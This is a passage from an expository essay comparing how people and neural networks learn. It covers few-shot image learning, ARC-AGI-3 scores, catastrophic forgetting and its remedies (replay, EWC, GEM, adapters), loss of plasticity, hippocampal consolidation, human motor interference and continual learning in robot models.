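By this measure the networks needed no more data than people, but they learned differently. People did about equally well on familiar and new images throughout, with an average difference of 0.2 percentage points. The networks did better on the training images first and caught up on the new ones later, with average differences of about 5 to 26 points. They seem to have learned details of particular pictures first and what the families had in common afterwards.

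The study is small. Huber and colleagues analysed only seven of the 12 participants, because four showed no clear improvement and one seemed to know the answers too early. Leaving out the four raises the human average. However, the table favours the networks by giving their best scores, since some got worse with further training, but people's scores after the last round.

Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *An empirical assay of view-invariant object learning in humans*, collected far more data and measured learning after every image. They had people distinguish between two new objects for 100 trials, with a different pair in each of 64 tasks. Each image appeared for a fifth of a second, and the objects varied in size, position, angle and background. People had to guess on the first trial, but after one image with feedback they were right 65 per cent of the time. They needed about four images to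 reach 75 per cent and about six to reach 90 per cent of their final performance. On the last trial, they averaged 87 per cent.

The researchers compared people with 1,932 models. Each model used part of a network trained on ImageNet to describe the image, and a simple learning rule to choose an answer from that description. Only the link between description and answer was learned during the task. All the models did worse than people over the first five trials, but many had matched or overtaken them by the last few.

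This helps to explain why Huber and colleagues found no human advantage. Their first test came after 36 training images, when most of the early gap that Lee and DiCarlo measured would probably have closed. As in the invented example of learners A and B, the comparison depends on the target. People are ahead if the target is a decent guess after two or three images, but may not be if it is high accuracy after a hundred.

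The choice of learning rule explained only 0.1 per cent of the variation in how closely models' results resembled people's. The choice of network, and of which layer supplied the description, explained 99.4 per cent. In this task, what a model had learned before the experiment therefore mattered far more than its learning rule. The seven rules were all fairly similar, though, so a very different one might matter more.

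### Puzzles without instructions

The ARC-AGI tests measure how well a system can work out something new. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, instead uses small games, all of which people can solve. The games have no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal, much like the people in the Atari experiment.

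The best AI model scored 0.50 per cent when the benchmark was released, according to the April revision of the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In July, the foundation reported a score of 30.16 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. On 3 September, it published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which gives two scores for the model, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent.

The two results come from different harnesses, the software that shows the model each state of the game, passes its moves back and manages the record of earlier play. That record matters a great deal in a long game, because the model learns the rules in context and can use only what remains in its input. The 62.7 per cent came from the standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and the 99.9 per cent came from one that uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's input.

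The lower figure is better for comparing models, and the foundation treats it that way. The higher one is arguably better for comparing models with people, since people also play with their own memory and their own way of deciding what to remember. On either figure, by September 2026 a model could learn most of these games without further training. The model had already undergone a vast amount of pretraining, so the result is evidence that it can learn fast when it starts with a lot of prior knowledge, as a person does, but not that it can learn efficiently from scratch.

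A commenter on the LessWrong essay argues that even supposedly abstract tests such as ARC depend on human priors, and cites the paper *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*. The claim is plausible for the grid puzzles. A person can see at a glance that a shape has moved or that a pattern is symmetrical. A language model that receives the grid as a line of text has to infer which cells line up vertically before it can detect the shape. Some of people's early advantage on these puzzles may therefore have come from sight rather than from a better ability to infer rules.

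Researchers could check this by adapting Dubey and colleagues' method, giving people the same puzzles as rows of symbols, with no visible shapes, and seeing how many more examples they needed. The games in ARC-AGI-3 probably don't avoid the problem, because people also know a lot about games, including that there is usually a goal to find.

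## Why neural networks forget when tasks come one after another

A network with just two weights is enough to show how catastrophic forgetting happens and what the main remedies do about it.

### Two tasks and two weights

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two weights, w₁ and w₂, and its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Both weights start at zero.

In task A, the input is (1, 1) and the correct output is 2. The network initially outputs 0. Because the two inputs are equal, training raises both weights equally until each is 1, which gives the correct output.

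In task B, the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 0, but the network answers 1. The second input is zero, so the second weight has no effect on the answer and training does not change it. Training lowers the first weight to 0, which corrects the answer to B. But with weights of (0, 1), the network's answer to A is 1 instead of 2. The training program measured only the error on B, so it could not detect the damage to A.

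The weights (0, 2) would solve both tasks. Training on A alone doesn't single them out, because any two weights that add up to 2 solve A. Task B just requires the first weight to be 0. Only (0, 2) meets both requirements, and alternating between the tasks during training reaches these weights.

| Training step | Weights afterwards | Answer to A (should be 2) | Answer to B (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
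| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| A | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| A | (0.5, 1.5) | 2 | 0.5 |
| B | (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 0 |
| A | (0.25, 1.75) | 2 | 0.25 |
| B | (0, 1.75) | 1.75 | 0 |

Each round halves the remaining error. Training on B still undoes part of what the network learned from A, but it never changes the second weight, so whatever training on A adds to that weight stays.

In practice, joint training shuffles the examples from all the tasks together and updates the network on a few at a time. Each small batch is then a roughly fair sample of everything the network has to learn, so the updates tend to reduce the error on all the tasks. Engineers also shuffle the data for a single task, because a network trained on every picture of a cat and then every picture of a dog would tend to forget how to recognize cats.

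### Addition facts and word lists

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 how severe this forgetting could be. They first trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a 1 (1 + 1 through 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 through 1 + 9), as French (1999) describes in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. Once it had learned them all, they trained it on the 17 sums that include a 2.

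Within five rounds of training on the new sums, the network's score on the old ones had dropped from 100 to 20 per cent. After ten rounds it was 1 per cent, and by 15 it was zero.

People forget too, but more gradually. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as *dax* with *regal*, and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task. After the same amount of training on the new list, people could still recall about half of the old list, but the network could recall almost none of it.

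Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid forgetting in networks that studied items one after another. Further learning could also make the networks worse at telling studied items from new ones, whereas people normally get better at this with study. Ratcliff tried several changes to the design, including giving the network some knowledge beforehand, but none solved either problem.

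A network that gives wrong answers on an old task may still retain some of what it learned. French describes later work in which networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could relearn the old material very quickly. In other cases, more of the old learning was lost.

Animals may forget in a similar way. Rats in one experiment learned to expect food 40 seconds after a trial began, then after 8 seconds, then after 40 again. They took as long to make the second change as the first, so their original training seemed to give them no advantage. Rats that had learned both intervals together could later switch between them quickly. French suggests, as one reasonable interpretation, that the first group had catastrophically forgotten the 40-second interval.

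### Stability and plasticity

A learner needs *plasticity*, the ability to change in response to new information, and *stability*, the ability to keep what it already knows. A list of questions and answers is stable, because adding an entry doesn't change the others, but it can't answer a question that isn't on it. A neural network often can, because many examples have shaped the same weights. McCloskey, Cohen and Ratcliff realised that this sharing also makes the network forget, because learning a new task changes weights that earlier tasks depend on.

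Limiting how far the weights move can protect old learning, but it also limits new learning when the weights are moving in the wrong direction. In the two-weight network, suppose training on B stops halfway, at weights of (0.5, 1). The answer to A is then 1.5 and the answer to B is 0.5, so each is wrong by 0.5. Stopping earlier would reduce the error on A and increase the error on B by the same amount. Moving to (0, 2) instead would solve both tasks, so a remedy that finds a better direction can avoid the trade-off.

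### Replaying old examples

Replay restores joint training on a smaller scale. If the two-weight network stores its one example of task A and trains on it while learning B, its weights follow the alternating steps in the table and approach (0, 2).

With real tasks, a small store of old data may not represent everything the network learned. A large one takes up more space and makes each new task slower to learn. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues object in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) that the store has to grow in proportion to the number of tasks. Some organisations also can't keep or share the old data. A hospital, for instance, may be able to share a trained model but not the patient records it was trained on.

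Some networks generate imitations of old examples instead of storing the originals. But any mistakes in the imitations become part of the training data, and the network has to retain enough from the old tasks to generate the imitations.

A method called GEM stores examples from earlier tasks. If a proposed change to the weights would increase the error on those examples, GEM adjusts the change so that it no longer does. In the two-weight network, training on B lowers the first weight, and GEM raises the second to keep the error on the stored example of A from increasing. With small steps, the weights end up very close to (0, 2). GEM needs extra computation at each step, as well as the stored examples.

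### Protecting important weights

*Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) needs no old examples. After the network has learned task A, the program estimates how much each weight matters to A. While the network learns task B, a penalty then holds each weight near its old value, like a spring that is stiffer for more important weights. The quantity that training tries to reduce is

L(w) = L_B(w) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

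Here L_B is the error on task B, wᵢ is the current value of a weight, and wᵢ* is its value after task A. Fᵢ is the weight's estimated importance to A, and λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues derive the penalty from probability theory. In principle, what the network learned from A can be expressed as a probability for every possible setting of the weights, which then serves as the prior for B. Calculating all these probabilities would take far too much computation, so EWC approximates them with a separate bell curve for each weight, centred on the weight's old value. The curve is narrow if small changes to the weight would strongly affect performance on A. EWC measures this sensitivity with the Fisher information, which takes little computation even for a large network.

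The method fails on the two-weight example. Both weights affect the answer to A equally, so both have an importance of 1. If the error is half the square of the difference from the right answer and λ is 1, training on B minimises

½w₁² + ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − 1)²

The minimum is at (0.5, 1), the same halfway point as before. Raising λ to 9 moves it to (0.9, 1), where A gives 1.9, which is nearly right, but B gives 0.9. The two errors add up to 1 whatever the value of λ.

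EWC fails because it penalizes changes to each weight separately. Task A depends only on the sum of the two weights, so lowering one does no harm if the other rises by the same amount. A penalty that also included how pairs of weights jointly affect the task would allow the network to move to (0, 2). But for a network with a million weights, that penalty would need a table of a trillion numbers.

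The example is especially hard for EWC because only one pair of weights solves both tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues expect a large network to have many solutions to B, some close to its solution to A. They tested this on handwritten digits, creating each new task by rearranging the pixels of every image in a different fixed way. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier arrangements. Penalizing changes to every weight equally reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning the new arrangement properly. With EWC, the network learned many arrangements in sequence, and its error rate rose only modestly.

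They then trained a single network on ten Atari games, in a random order that returned to each game several times. They scored each game from 0 for random play to 1 for human-level play, so the maximum total was 10. The network learned several games with EWC, but with ordinary training it never learned to play more than one at a time, so its total stayed below 1.

EWC was only part of the Atari system, which also had a small number of weights for each game, a program that recognised which game it was playing, and replay of recent experience from each game. EWC began protecting what the system had learned about a game only after 20 million frames of play. The result therefore shows that EWC can reduce forgetting over long periods, but not that it can do so from little data.

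Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) tested EWC on digits with rearranged pixels and on rotated digits, in a replication also called *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. Networks trained with EWC again forgot much less than networks trained the ordinary way, and they learned new tasks slightly more slowly.

### Adding new parts

Another approach freezes the weights the network has already learned and adds new ones for each task. The two-weight network could keep (1, 1) for task A and add a correction of −1 to the first weight, applied only during task B. Both answers would then be right, and training on later tasks could not change them.

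However, the network grows with every task, and it can use the right weights only if the current task is identified. Later learning can't improve earlier skills either, because the old weights no longer change. DeepMind accepted similar drawbacks when it gave each of its table tennis robot's skills a separate network.

### Keeping updates sparse

A network may also forget less if each task changes only a small part of it. In the 1990s, French tried this with a method that strengthened the most active units for each example and weakened the rest. The active units for different examples then overlapped less, which greatly reduced forgetting as long as there weren't too many examples. But the network became worse at handling new examples and telling them apart, because it shared less of what it learned across examples.

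Learning a new task can make a network forget an old one even if it changes few weights, because the old task may depend on those weights. In the two-weight network, learning B changes only one weight, but A depends on it too. If A's input had been (0, 1), the tasks would have used different weights and learning B would not have affected A.

The sparse memory method of Lin and colleagues mostly avoids changing the memory slots that ordinary text uses, which is probably much of the reason it caused so little forgetting. It works less well if the new material depends on those same slots.

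Overlap can also be harmless when the tasks have a lot in common. French describes experiments in which researchers first trained a network on a random sample of examples from a very regular domain. Later examples followed the patterns the network had already learned, so training on them no longer interfered with the old ones. This is one reason forgetting in large pretrained models may differ from forgetting in a network that starts with random weights.

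### How the remedies compare

*MedCL-Bench* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested these approaches on a language model with 222 million weights. The model learned ten medical text tasks, such as answering questions and identifying interactions between drugs, in eight different orders. The table gives its average accuracy on all ten tasks at the end of training.

| Method | Average over eight orders | Lowest and highest |
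|---|---|---|
| Joint training on all ten tasks | 76.1 | 75.2–77.0 |
| New weights for each task (adapters) | 72.5 | 72.0–73.3 |
| Stored examples used as a check (GEM) | 70.9 | 66.8–73.7 |
| Replay of stored examples | 60.3 | 58.1–63.6 |
| Equal penalty on all weights | 59.1 | 51.9–69.9 |
| Replay of generated examples | 52.1 | 47.7–54.7 |
| EWC | 48.1 | 41.3–56.2 |
| One task after another, unprotected | 28.5 | 19.4–36.2 |

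Adding new weights came within four points of joint training, and the order of the tasks hardly affected it. It also gave the best retention for its computing time. But a form of LoRA that trained only 2.5 million weights averaged 42, so training few weights isn't enough to prevent forgetting.

EWC did worse than an equal penalty on all weights, the reverse of what Kirkpatrick and colleagues found with handwritten digits. One possible reason is that the medical model was pretrained, so it could learn the new tasks without changing its weights much.

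The ranking also depended on the model. In a shorter test that used a different model with 600 million weights, and only one task order, GEM scored 38 instead of 69, the adapters scored 60 instead of 68, and unprotected training scored 41 instead of 23.

None of the methods produced much forward transfer, meaning that learning earlier tasks generally did not make the model better at the next task before it trained on that task. Continual learning also includes building on earlier knowledge, so the methods achieved only part of it.

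In *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of work on large language models, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) reach similar conclusions about the resources each method needs. Replay needs the most storage, while penalties need little and don't slow the finished model down. Adding new parts takes relatively little training and can almost eliminate forgetting, but the parts accumulate and make it harder for learning one task to improve performance on another. The researchers judge this approach best suited to fine-tuning, with replay still competitive in pretraining. They base these qualitative judgements on many studies, and still regard combining old and new knowledge smoothly as an unsolved problem.

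### When a network stops learning

Besides forgetting old tasks, a network may become steadily worse at learning new ones after long training on changing tasks. Researchers call this *loss of plasticity*, and it can happen even when the network doesn't have to remember the old tasks.

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) showed that a network can become worse at learning new tasks. In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish two kinds of ImageNet photograph, then a new pair, and so on for thousands of pairs. The researchers tested it only on the current pair, so forgetting could not lower its score. An earlier version of the paper reports that accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early pair to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no intermediate layers.

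In another experiment, a network learned to recognise five kinds of image, then five more at a time until there were 100. It continued to train on the old kinds along with the new. At first its earlier training helped, but eventually it did worse than a network trained from scratch on the same images. Replaying old data therefore doesn't necessarily prevent loss of plasticity. A simulated four-legged robot also got worse at learning to walk as the researchers repeatedly changed the friction of the floor.

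Several changes inside the network seem to contribute. Some units stop responding to any input, so they no longer affect the answer and training can't correct them. Other units become too similar to one another to add anything useful. The weights also tend to grow, so a training step of the same size changes them relatively less. A new network has small, varied weights, which are a good starting point for learning, but ordinary training doesn't restore that variety.

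*Continual backpropagation*, the method that Dohare and colleagues propose, helps a network keep its ability to learn by occasionally replacing a few of its least useful units with new ones. To choose them, the program keeps a running estimate of how much each unit contributes to the network's output. Each new unit gets random incoming weights, but its outgoing weights start at zero so that it doesn't immediately change the output. The program also protects new units from replacement for a while so that they have time to become useful.

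With this method, the network continued to learn well through thousands of tasks. But the method does not solve catastrophic forgetting, because a unit that contributes little to the current task may have been important to an old one, and replacing it could destroy what remained of that skill.

Dohare and colleagues conclude that ordinary training is not enough for continual learning without a steady source of random variation. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives some reason to doubt that randomness is essential. It identifies several separate causes of plasticity loss, so fixing only one was often not enough. But in many of the paper's tests it worked well to combine two common techniques that don't add randomness, one that keeps the signals within each layer on a similar scale and one that steadily shrinks the weights.

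*Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks* (Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues, 2025) compared replacing whole units with replacing individual weights. Replacing weights worked better in small networks and in networks that already rescaled their signals. The two methods worked equally well in larger networks without rescaling.

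## How people keep old skills while learning new ones

Engineers reduce forgetting in neural networks by replaying old examples, protecting important weights or adding new parts to the network. The brain may use some version of all three, and the best-developed theory is about replay.

### A fast learner and a slow one

McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, proposed that the brain has two learning systems that make up for each other's weaknesses. The neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns slowly, while the hippocampus, a small structure deep inside each half of the brain, learns fast.

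On this account, the neocortex learns much as an artificial neural network does. Each experience slightly changes many of its connections, and the changes add up over many repetitions. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016), an update of the theory, gives two reasons why this learning has to be slow. Any one experience is only a small sample of the world, so a learner that changed a lot after each one would be influenced too much by the latest. The right change to one connection also depends on all the others, so the signals for correcting it are weak and noisy until the network has some structure. Large changes would also cause catastrophic forgetting.

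But people need to learn some things from a single experience. In Kumaran and colleagues' example, someone who meets a lion at a watering hole needs to avoid the place from then on. The hippocampus can store such an event quickly because it gives each experience its own pattern of activity in a small share of its cells. Even similar experiences have patterns that overlap very little, so storing one does little damage to another. Later, seeing the watering hole can reactivate part of the pattern, which brings back the rest.

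The hippocampus would not be enough by itself. Its capacity is limited, and keeping experiences separate makes it hard to learn what they have in common. French's networks had the same problem when he reduced the overlap between examples.

According to the theory, the neocortex gradually learns from the hippocampus, a process researchers call *consolidation*. When the hippocampus reactivates a stored event, it also reactivates the matching activity in the neocortex, which slightly changes the connections there. This happens during recall, rehearsal, rest and sleep. Reactivated events are mixed in with new experiences and other memories, so the neocortex can learn the new material without losing the old. Eventually the neocortex can produce the memory without the hippocampus.

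A person may therefore encounter tasks one after another but learn them partly from a mixture inside the brain. This would be partly joint training, so it wouldn't meet the strict definition of sequential learning.

### Evidence from amnesia and sleep

In the 1950s, surgeons treating a patient known as HM removed large parts of the hippocampus and nearby tissue from both sides of his brain. Afterwards he had great difficulty remembering anything new. He had also lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation, but his older memories and his intellect seemed intact. McClelland and colleagues describe the same pattern in other patients with such damage, some of whom lost memories going back 15 years or more. According to the theory, the patients lost the memories that the neocortex had not yet learned.

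Experiments on rats and monkeys indicate that memories grow stronger outside the hippocampus after learning. In three experiments, animals remembered more when the hippocampus was damaged longer after learning, even though the memory was older when researchers tested it. In two of the rat experiments, damage within a day of learning reduced performance to chance, and later damage did much less harm. A simpler explanation is that the brain stores every memory twice from the start and the copy in the hippocampus fades sooner. That would explain why hippocampal damage matters less for old memories, but not why the animals remembered more after later damage, because the copy outside the hippocampus should not improve with age.

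Researchers also have direct evidence of replay. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus are active only in particular places, so they fire in sequence as the rat walks through a maze. The sequence recurs about ten times faster during rest and sleep. Kumaran and colleagues cite an experiment that tested whether replay matters for memory. After mice had learned to fear a place, researchers used light to block signals from one part of the hippocampus. This reduced the bursts of activity that can contain replay, and the mice consolidated the memory less well.

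These experiments show that the hippocampus helps make new memories last, and that replay probably does too. They do not show that replay protects *old* memories from new learning, the part of the theory that matters most for catastrophic forgetting. Support for that part comes largely from simulations. In *Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks*, a simulated network's performance on its first task fell to chance (0.52) after it learned a second. The network retained the first task if the researchers mixed training on the two tasks or added periods of sleep-like activity. This shows that the mechanism can work, but not that the brain relies on it.

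### What remains disputed

Researchers disagree about whether all memories eventually become independent of the hippocampus. *Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* compares the standard view with the *multiple trace theory*. Under this theory, recalling an event creates further traces of it in the hippocampus, and some memories depend on the hippocampus for life. Kumaran and colleagues accept that the specific details of an event may remain dependent in this way.

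Researchers have revised the claim that the neocortex always learns slowly. New information that fits what a person already knows can become part of that knowledge quickly.

Replay is also unlikely to be a representative sample of past experience. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the brain replays rewarding or surprising events more often, which would let it practise rare but important ones more often than they happen. But opportunities for replay are limited. In the simulation in *A model of bi-directional interactions between complementary learning systems for memory consolidation*, experiences competed for these opportunities, so one experience could weaken the memory of another even when the two were unrelated.

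The theory has the most trouble explaining the skills that people are said to keep so well. Patients with hippocampal damage can still learn to trace a figure seen only in a mirror or to read mirror-reversed print, and they improve from session to session. If people can learn such skills without the hippocampus, hippocampal replay probably doesn't preserve them. McClelland and colleagues suspect that the brain regions involved in skills also learn by small, gradual changes. But small changes alone don't prevent forgetting, so something else must protect skills such as a tennis stroke.

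### When a second skill disrupts the first

People's movement skills can interfere with one another too. In *Consolidation in human motor memory*, Brashers-Krug, Shadmehr and Bizzi (1996) found that learning a second movement task immediately after a first disrupted retention of the first, but learning it four hours later did not.

In a typical experiment, a person holds the handle of a robot arm and reaches for a target while the arm pushes the hand off course. With practice, the person learns to compensate. The second task often reverses the push, so the learned correction is now wrong. Shadmehr and Brashers-Krug (1997), in *Functional Stages in the Formation of Human Long-Term Motor Memory*, found that people could retain two conflicting tasks only if about five hours separated the training sessions. *The Intersection of Offline Learning and Rehabilitation* reports that gaps of 5 minutes,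 30 minutes and 2.5 hours led to forgetting, compared with gaps of 5.5 or 24 hours.

Some studies have found that waiting doesn't help. *Reduction in Learning Rates Associated with Anterograde Interference* describes a study in which the second task interfered completely even after 24 hours. *The influence of catch trials on the consolidation of motor memory* likewise reports no lasting benefit from the first task, even though people learned the second a day later. When these people returned to the first task, their movements initially showed the influence of the second. They might still have had the first memory, but with the more recent one blocking it. A poor score on a retest doesn't show whether a memory is gone or blocked by another.

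A skill can still change after consolidation. Mattar and Ostry (2007) gave people a changing series of movement tasks over a month and found that participants' performance reflected a weighted average of everything they had learned.

These tasks are close to a worst case, because they demand opposite responses in nearly identical situations. Skills that conflict less may not interfere at all. In *Additional Intra- or Inter-session Balance Tasks Do Not Interfere*, one group stopped practising a balance task and learned another, while a second group continued with the first. The group that switched did slightly better on the first task, if anything. Tennis and driving are probably even less likely to interfere with each other than two balance tasks are.

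### Losing a first language

Most people who learn a second language keep hearing or using their first. Children adopted into another country often don't, so they get no practice in their first language while they learn a new one.

*Brain Imaging of Language Plasticity in Adopted Adults* (Pallier, Dehaene and colleagues, 2003) studied adults born in Korea and adopted by French families as children. They spoke fluent French and reported no memory of Korean. On tests of Korean, they did no better than French people who had never learned it. Their brain scans also showed no specific response to Korean compared with languages they had never known.

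Adoptees who seem to have lost their birth language look like a human case of catastrophic forgetting, but relearning can reveal knowledge that other tests miss. In *Early Development of Abstract Language Knowledge*, Choi, Cutler and Broersma (2017) trained Korean-born adoptees in the Netherlands to distinguish Korean consonants that have no counterpart in Dutch. The adoptees learned faster than Dutch people without that background, and their pronunciation improved more. Even those who had left Korea before they could talk had this advantage. Some knowledge of Korean sounds had evidently survived many years without use, much as some networks can quickly relearn a task they seem to have lost.

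The adoptees' advantage was in learning speech sounds, which doesn't mean that they retain Korean words or grammar. Their loss of Korean could have come from either disuse or interference, because they stopped hearing Korean and started learning French at about the same time. An artificial network's weights don't change while it is idle, so it forgets only because of new training.

### Giving people and networks the same tasks

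Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, had people and neural networks learn which trees to plant in two gardens. The trees varied in how leafy and how branchy they were. In one garden only leafiness mattered, and in the other only branchiness. Participants saw a picture of the garden before each tree and had to work out from the rewards which feature mattered there.

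During training, about 200 people each saw 200 trees in one garden and 200 in another. One group finished the first garden before starting the second. Another group switched gardens every 20 trees, a third switched every two trees, and a fourth saw the gardens in random order. All four groups then took a test on new trees, with the gardens mixed and no feedback.

The group trained in blocks of 200 did best overall and beat the random group by a moderate margin. It did better even on trials where the garden had just changed, although it had experienced only one change in training. People trained on a random mixture were more likely to use a single compromise rule for both gardens.

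In a second experiment, again with about 200 people, the correct rules combined leafiness and branchiness in ways that are hard to put into words. People who had trained in blocks were no longer more accurate. They still separated the two rules better, but they made more random errors.

Networks learned both tasks almost perfectly from mixed training, but with training in blocks, their accuracy on the old task fell to chance after each switch. Flesch and colleagues then trained another network to compress and reconstruct pictures of the trees, without gardens or rewards. Giving the first kind of network what this one had learned reduced the forgetting but did not eliminate it. Prior knowledge seemed to help people too, since those who tended to sort the trees by leafiness and branchiness before the experiment benefited most from training in blocks.

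*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* suggests that blocks generally help people when a short rule governs the task, and mixing helps when no such rule exists. That would fit the baseball result, since a batter can't reduce hitting a curveball to a short rule. It fits the second tree experiment less well, because mixing did neither better nor worse than blocks there.

Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, found that people can also forget much as networks do. They analysed data from 305 people who learned where six imaginary plants grew on a circular map in summer and in winter (task A). The winter location was always a fixed angle from the summer one, such as 120 degrees clockwise. People saw each plant ten times in each season, then learned the locations of six new plants (task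 B) before returning to task A.

The angle was the same in both tasks for one group, changed by 30 degrees for another, and changed by 180 degrees for a third. For each person, a simple network learned from the same plants in the same order.

Both people and networks found task B easier to start when its rule was the same as or close to the old one. But when the networks returned to task A after a 30-degree change, they applied the new rule to the old plants, so they had forgotten the old rule completely. After a 180-degree change, they learned the new rule more slowly but kept the old one. People showed the same pattern less strongly. They were more likely to misapply the new rule after the small change than after the large one, by somewhere between 8 and 31 percentage points.

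People differed sharply, which the average does not show. Of the 80 in the 30-degree group who had learned task B, 38 mostly used the new rule when they returned to task A, while the other 42 went back to the old rule. Holton and colleagues call the first group *lumpers* and the second *splitters*. The researchers imitated the two groups by changing the size of a network's initial weights. With small initial weights, the network used the same internal patterns for both tasks, and with large ones it kept the patterns more separate.

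| Measure | Lumpers | Splitters | Networks with shared patterns | Networks with separate patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy at the start of task B | −0.06 | −0.21 | −0.17 | −0.43 |
| Accuracy on a plant whose winter location they never saw | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy on summer locations, which follow no rule | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Remembering which task a plant came from | 76% | 90% | – | – |

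An accuracy of 1 means exactly right, and random guesses would average 0.5. The splitters had better retention and were better at remembering individual plants, but they were worse than the lumpers at applying a rule to something new. So the lumpers were not simply paying less attention.

The test can't fully separate forgetting the old rule from assuming that the new one had replaced it, because nobody told the participants that the old rule applied again. It is also unknown whether someone who is a lumper with plants would be one when learning languages or sports.

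### How the two experiments fit together

Learning one task at a time helped participants in Flesch and colleagues' tree experiment, but many participants in Holton and colleagues' plant experiment lost the first task when they learned this way. The tree experiment varied the order of practice for two unrelated rules, and a picture showed which rule applied. The plant experiment kept the order fixed and varied how similar the rules were, and only the new plants marked the change. Together, the results suggest that people can keep two tasks apart when the rules are clearly different or the situation signals which to use, but have difficulty when the tasks are similar and the boundary is unclear. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* also found interference in people and networks when tasks were similar but not identical.

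The networks' results differ for another reason. They forgot unrelated rules for trees but remembered very different rules for plants. In the tree experiment, similar pictures needed different answers in the two gardens, so both tasks used many of the same weights. In the plant experiment, each plant had its own input, so training on task B couldn't change the first-layer weights for task A's plants. This gave the old task some protection that networks working from pictures don't have.

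Neither experiment provides much evidence about consolidation. The plant experiment took about 35 minutes, so participants didn't have the hours or the night's sleep that might have protected their memory of the first rule. Holton and colleagues acknowledge that their networks omit any contribution the hippocampus makes over longer periods.

### Contexts, stable connections and daily use

People may also avoid interference by using partly separate circuits in different contexts. Flesch and colleagues later built this into a network. The network learns to use a signal for the current task to switch on some units and suppress others, so learning one task has little effect on the units used for the other. The signal also fades slowly, so when tasks alternate, some of the previous task's signal remains and the network learns a compromise. With both features, the network could learn two tasks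 in sequence without forgetting and did worse with mixed training, as people had. But the researchers designed the model to reproduce that pattern, so its success shows only that this is a possible explanation.

Brain studies provide some evidence for this. *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* reports scans of 32 people doing the tree task after training had raised their accuracy from 64 to 88 per cent. Their brains represented the two tasks in largely separate patterns. Holton and colleagues also cite a study in mice in which the separation of such patterns was related to how much interference each animal suffered. The circuits can share cells, since the same cell can take part in many patterns.

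This kind of protection depends on knowing which context applies. With everyday skills, that is usually easy to tell, because a steering wheel is nothing like a tennis racket. The robot arm experiments give few such cues, which may be one reason people do so badly on them.

Another possibility is that the brain makes important connections harder to change. Elastic weight consolidation imitates this in artificial networks. Holton and colleagues tried it on their plant task, along with replay and separate modules, but none of these reproduced the splitters' behaviour as well as the networks with large initial weights did. They suggest that stabilising connections may take longer than their experiment lasted.

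The simplest way to keep an old skill is to keep using it, as learner drivers do with reading when they look at road signs. Daily use can't be the only protection, because people can often ride a bicycle after years without practice. But little of what they learn in those years conflicts with cycling. The Korean adoptees lost nearly all of their first language after they stopped using it and had to learn another for the same purposes.

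## Language models and robots: joint training, training in stages and learning on the job

Most experiments on forgetting use fairly small networks and a few similar tasks. Developers of large AI systems combine joint and sequential training on a much larger scale, so their models are a test of how much machines still need tasks to be mixed during training.

### One network for many tasks

In 2022, DeepMind's Gato learned 604 tasks from one mixture of recorded examples. A single set of weights could play Atari games, describe pictures, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. The following year, the Open X-Embodiment project pooled recordings from 22 robots. Models trained on the pool generally did better than models that laboratories had trained on small datasets of their own. Where a laboratory had plenty of data, the pool helped a much larger model but not a small one. This suggests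 that when a network is too small for all its tasks, learning some of them limits how well it learns the others.

Many of the general robot models of 2025 and 2026 are *vision-language-action models*, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually start with a model pretrained on pictures and text from the internet, then train it on recordings of many robots.

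Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, taught one such model, π0.5, to do five tasks with one real robot arm and five with two arms. The tasks included stacking objects and folding clothes. The table gives the one-arm scores out of 100, with credit for partly finished attempts.

| Training | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Average |
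|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy for each task | 100 | 97.5 | 100 | 52 | 85 | 86.9 |
| All five tasks jointly | 97.5 | 95 | 33.3 | 92 | 95 | 82.6 |
| One task after another | 20 | 0 | 20 | 32 | 85 | 31.4 |
| One after another, with replay | 100 | 95 | 100 | 96 | 95 | 97.2 |

Joint training raised the score on the fourth task from 52 to 92 but lowered the score on the third from 100 to 33. Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to conflicting weight updates from different tasks. They gave joint training and replay the same amount of computation, so joint training might have matched replay if it had been given more.

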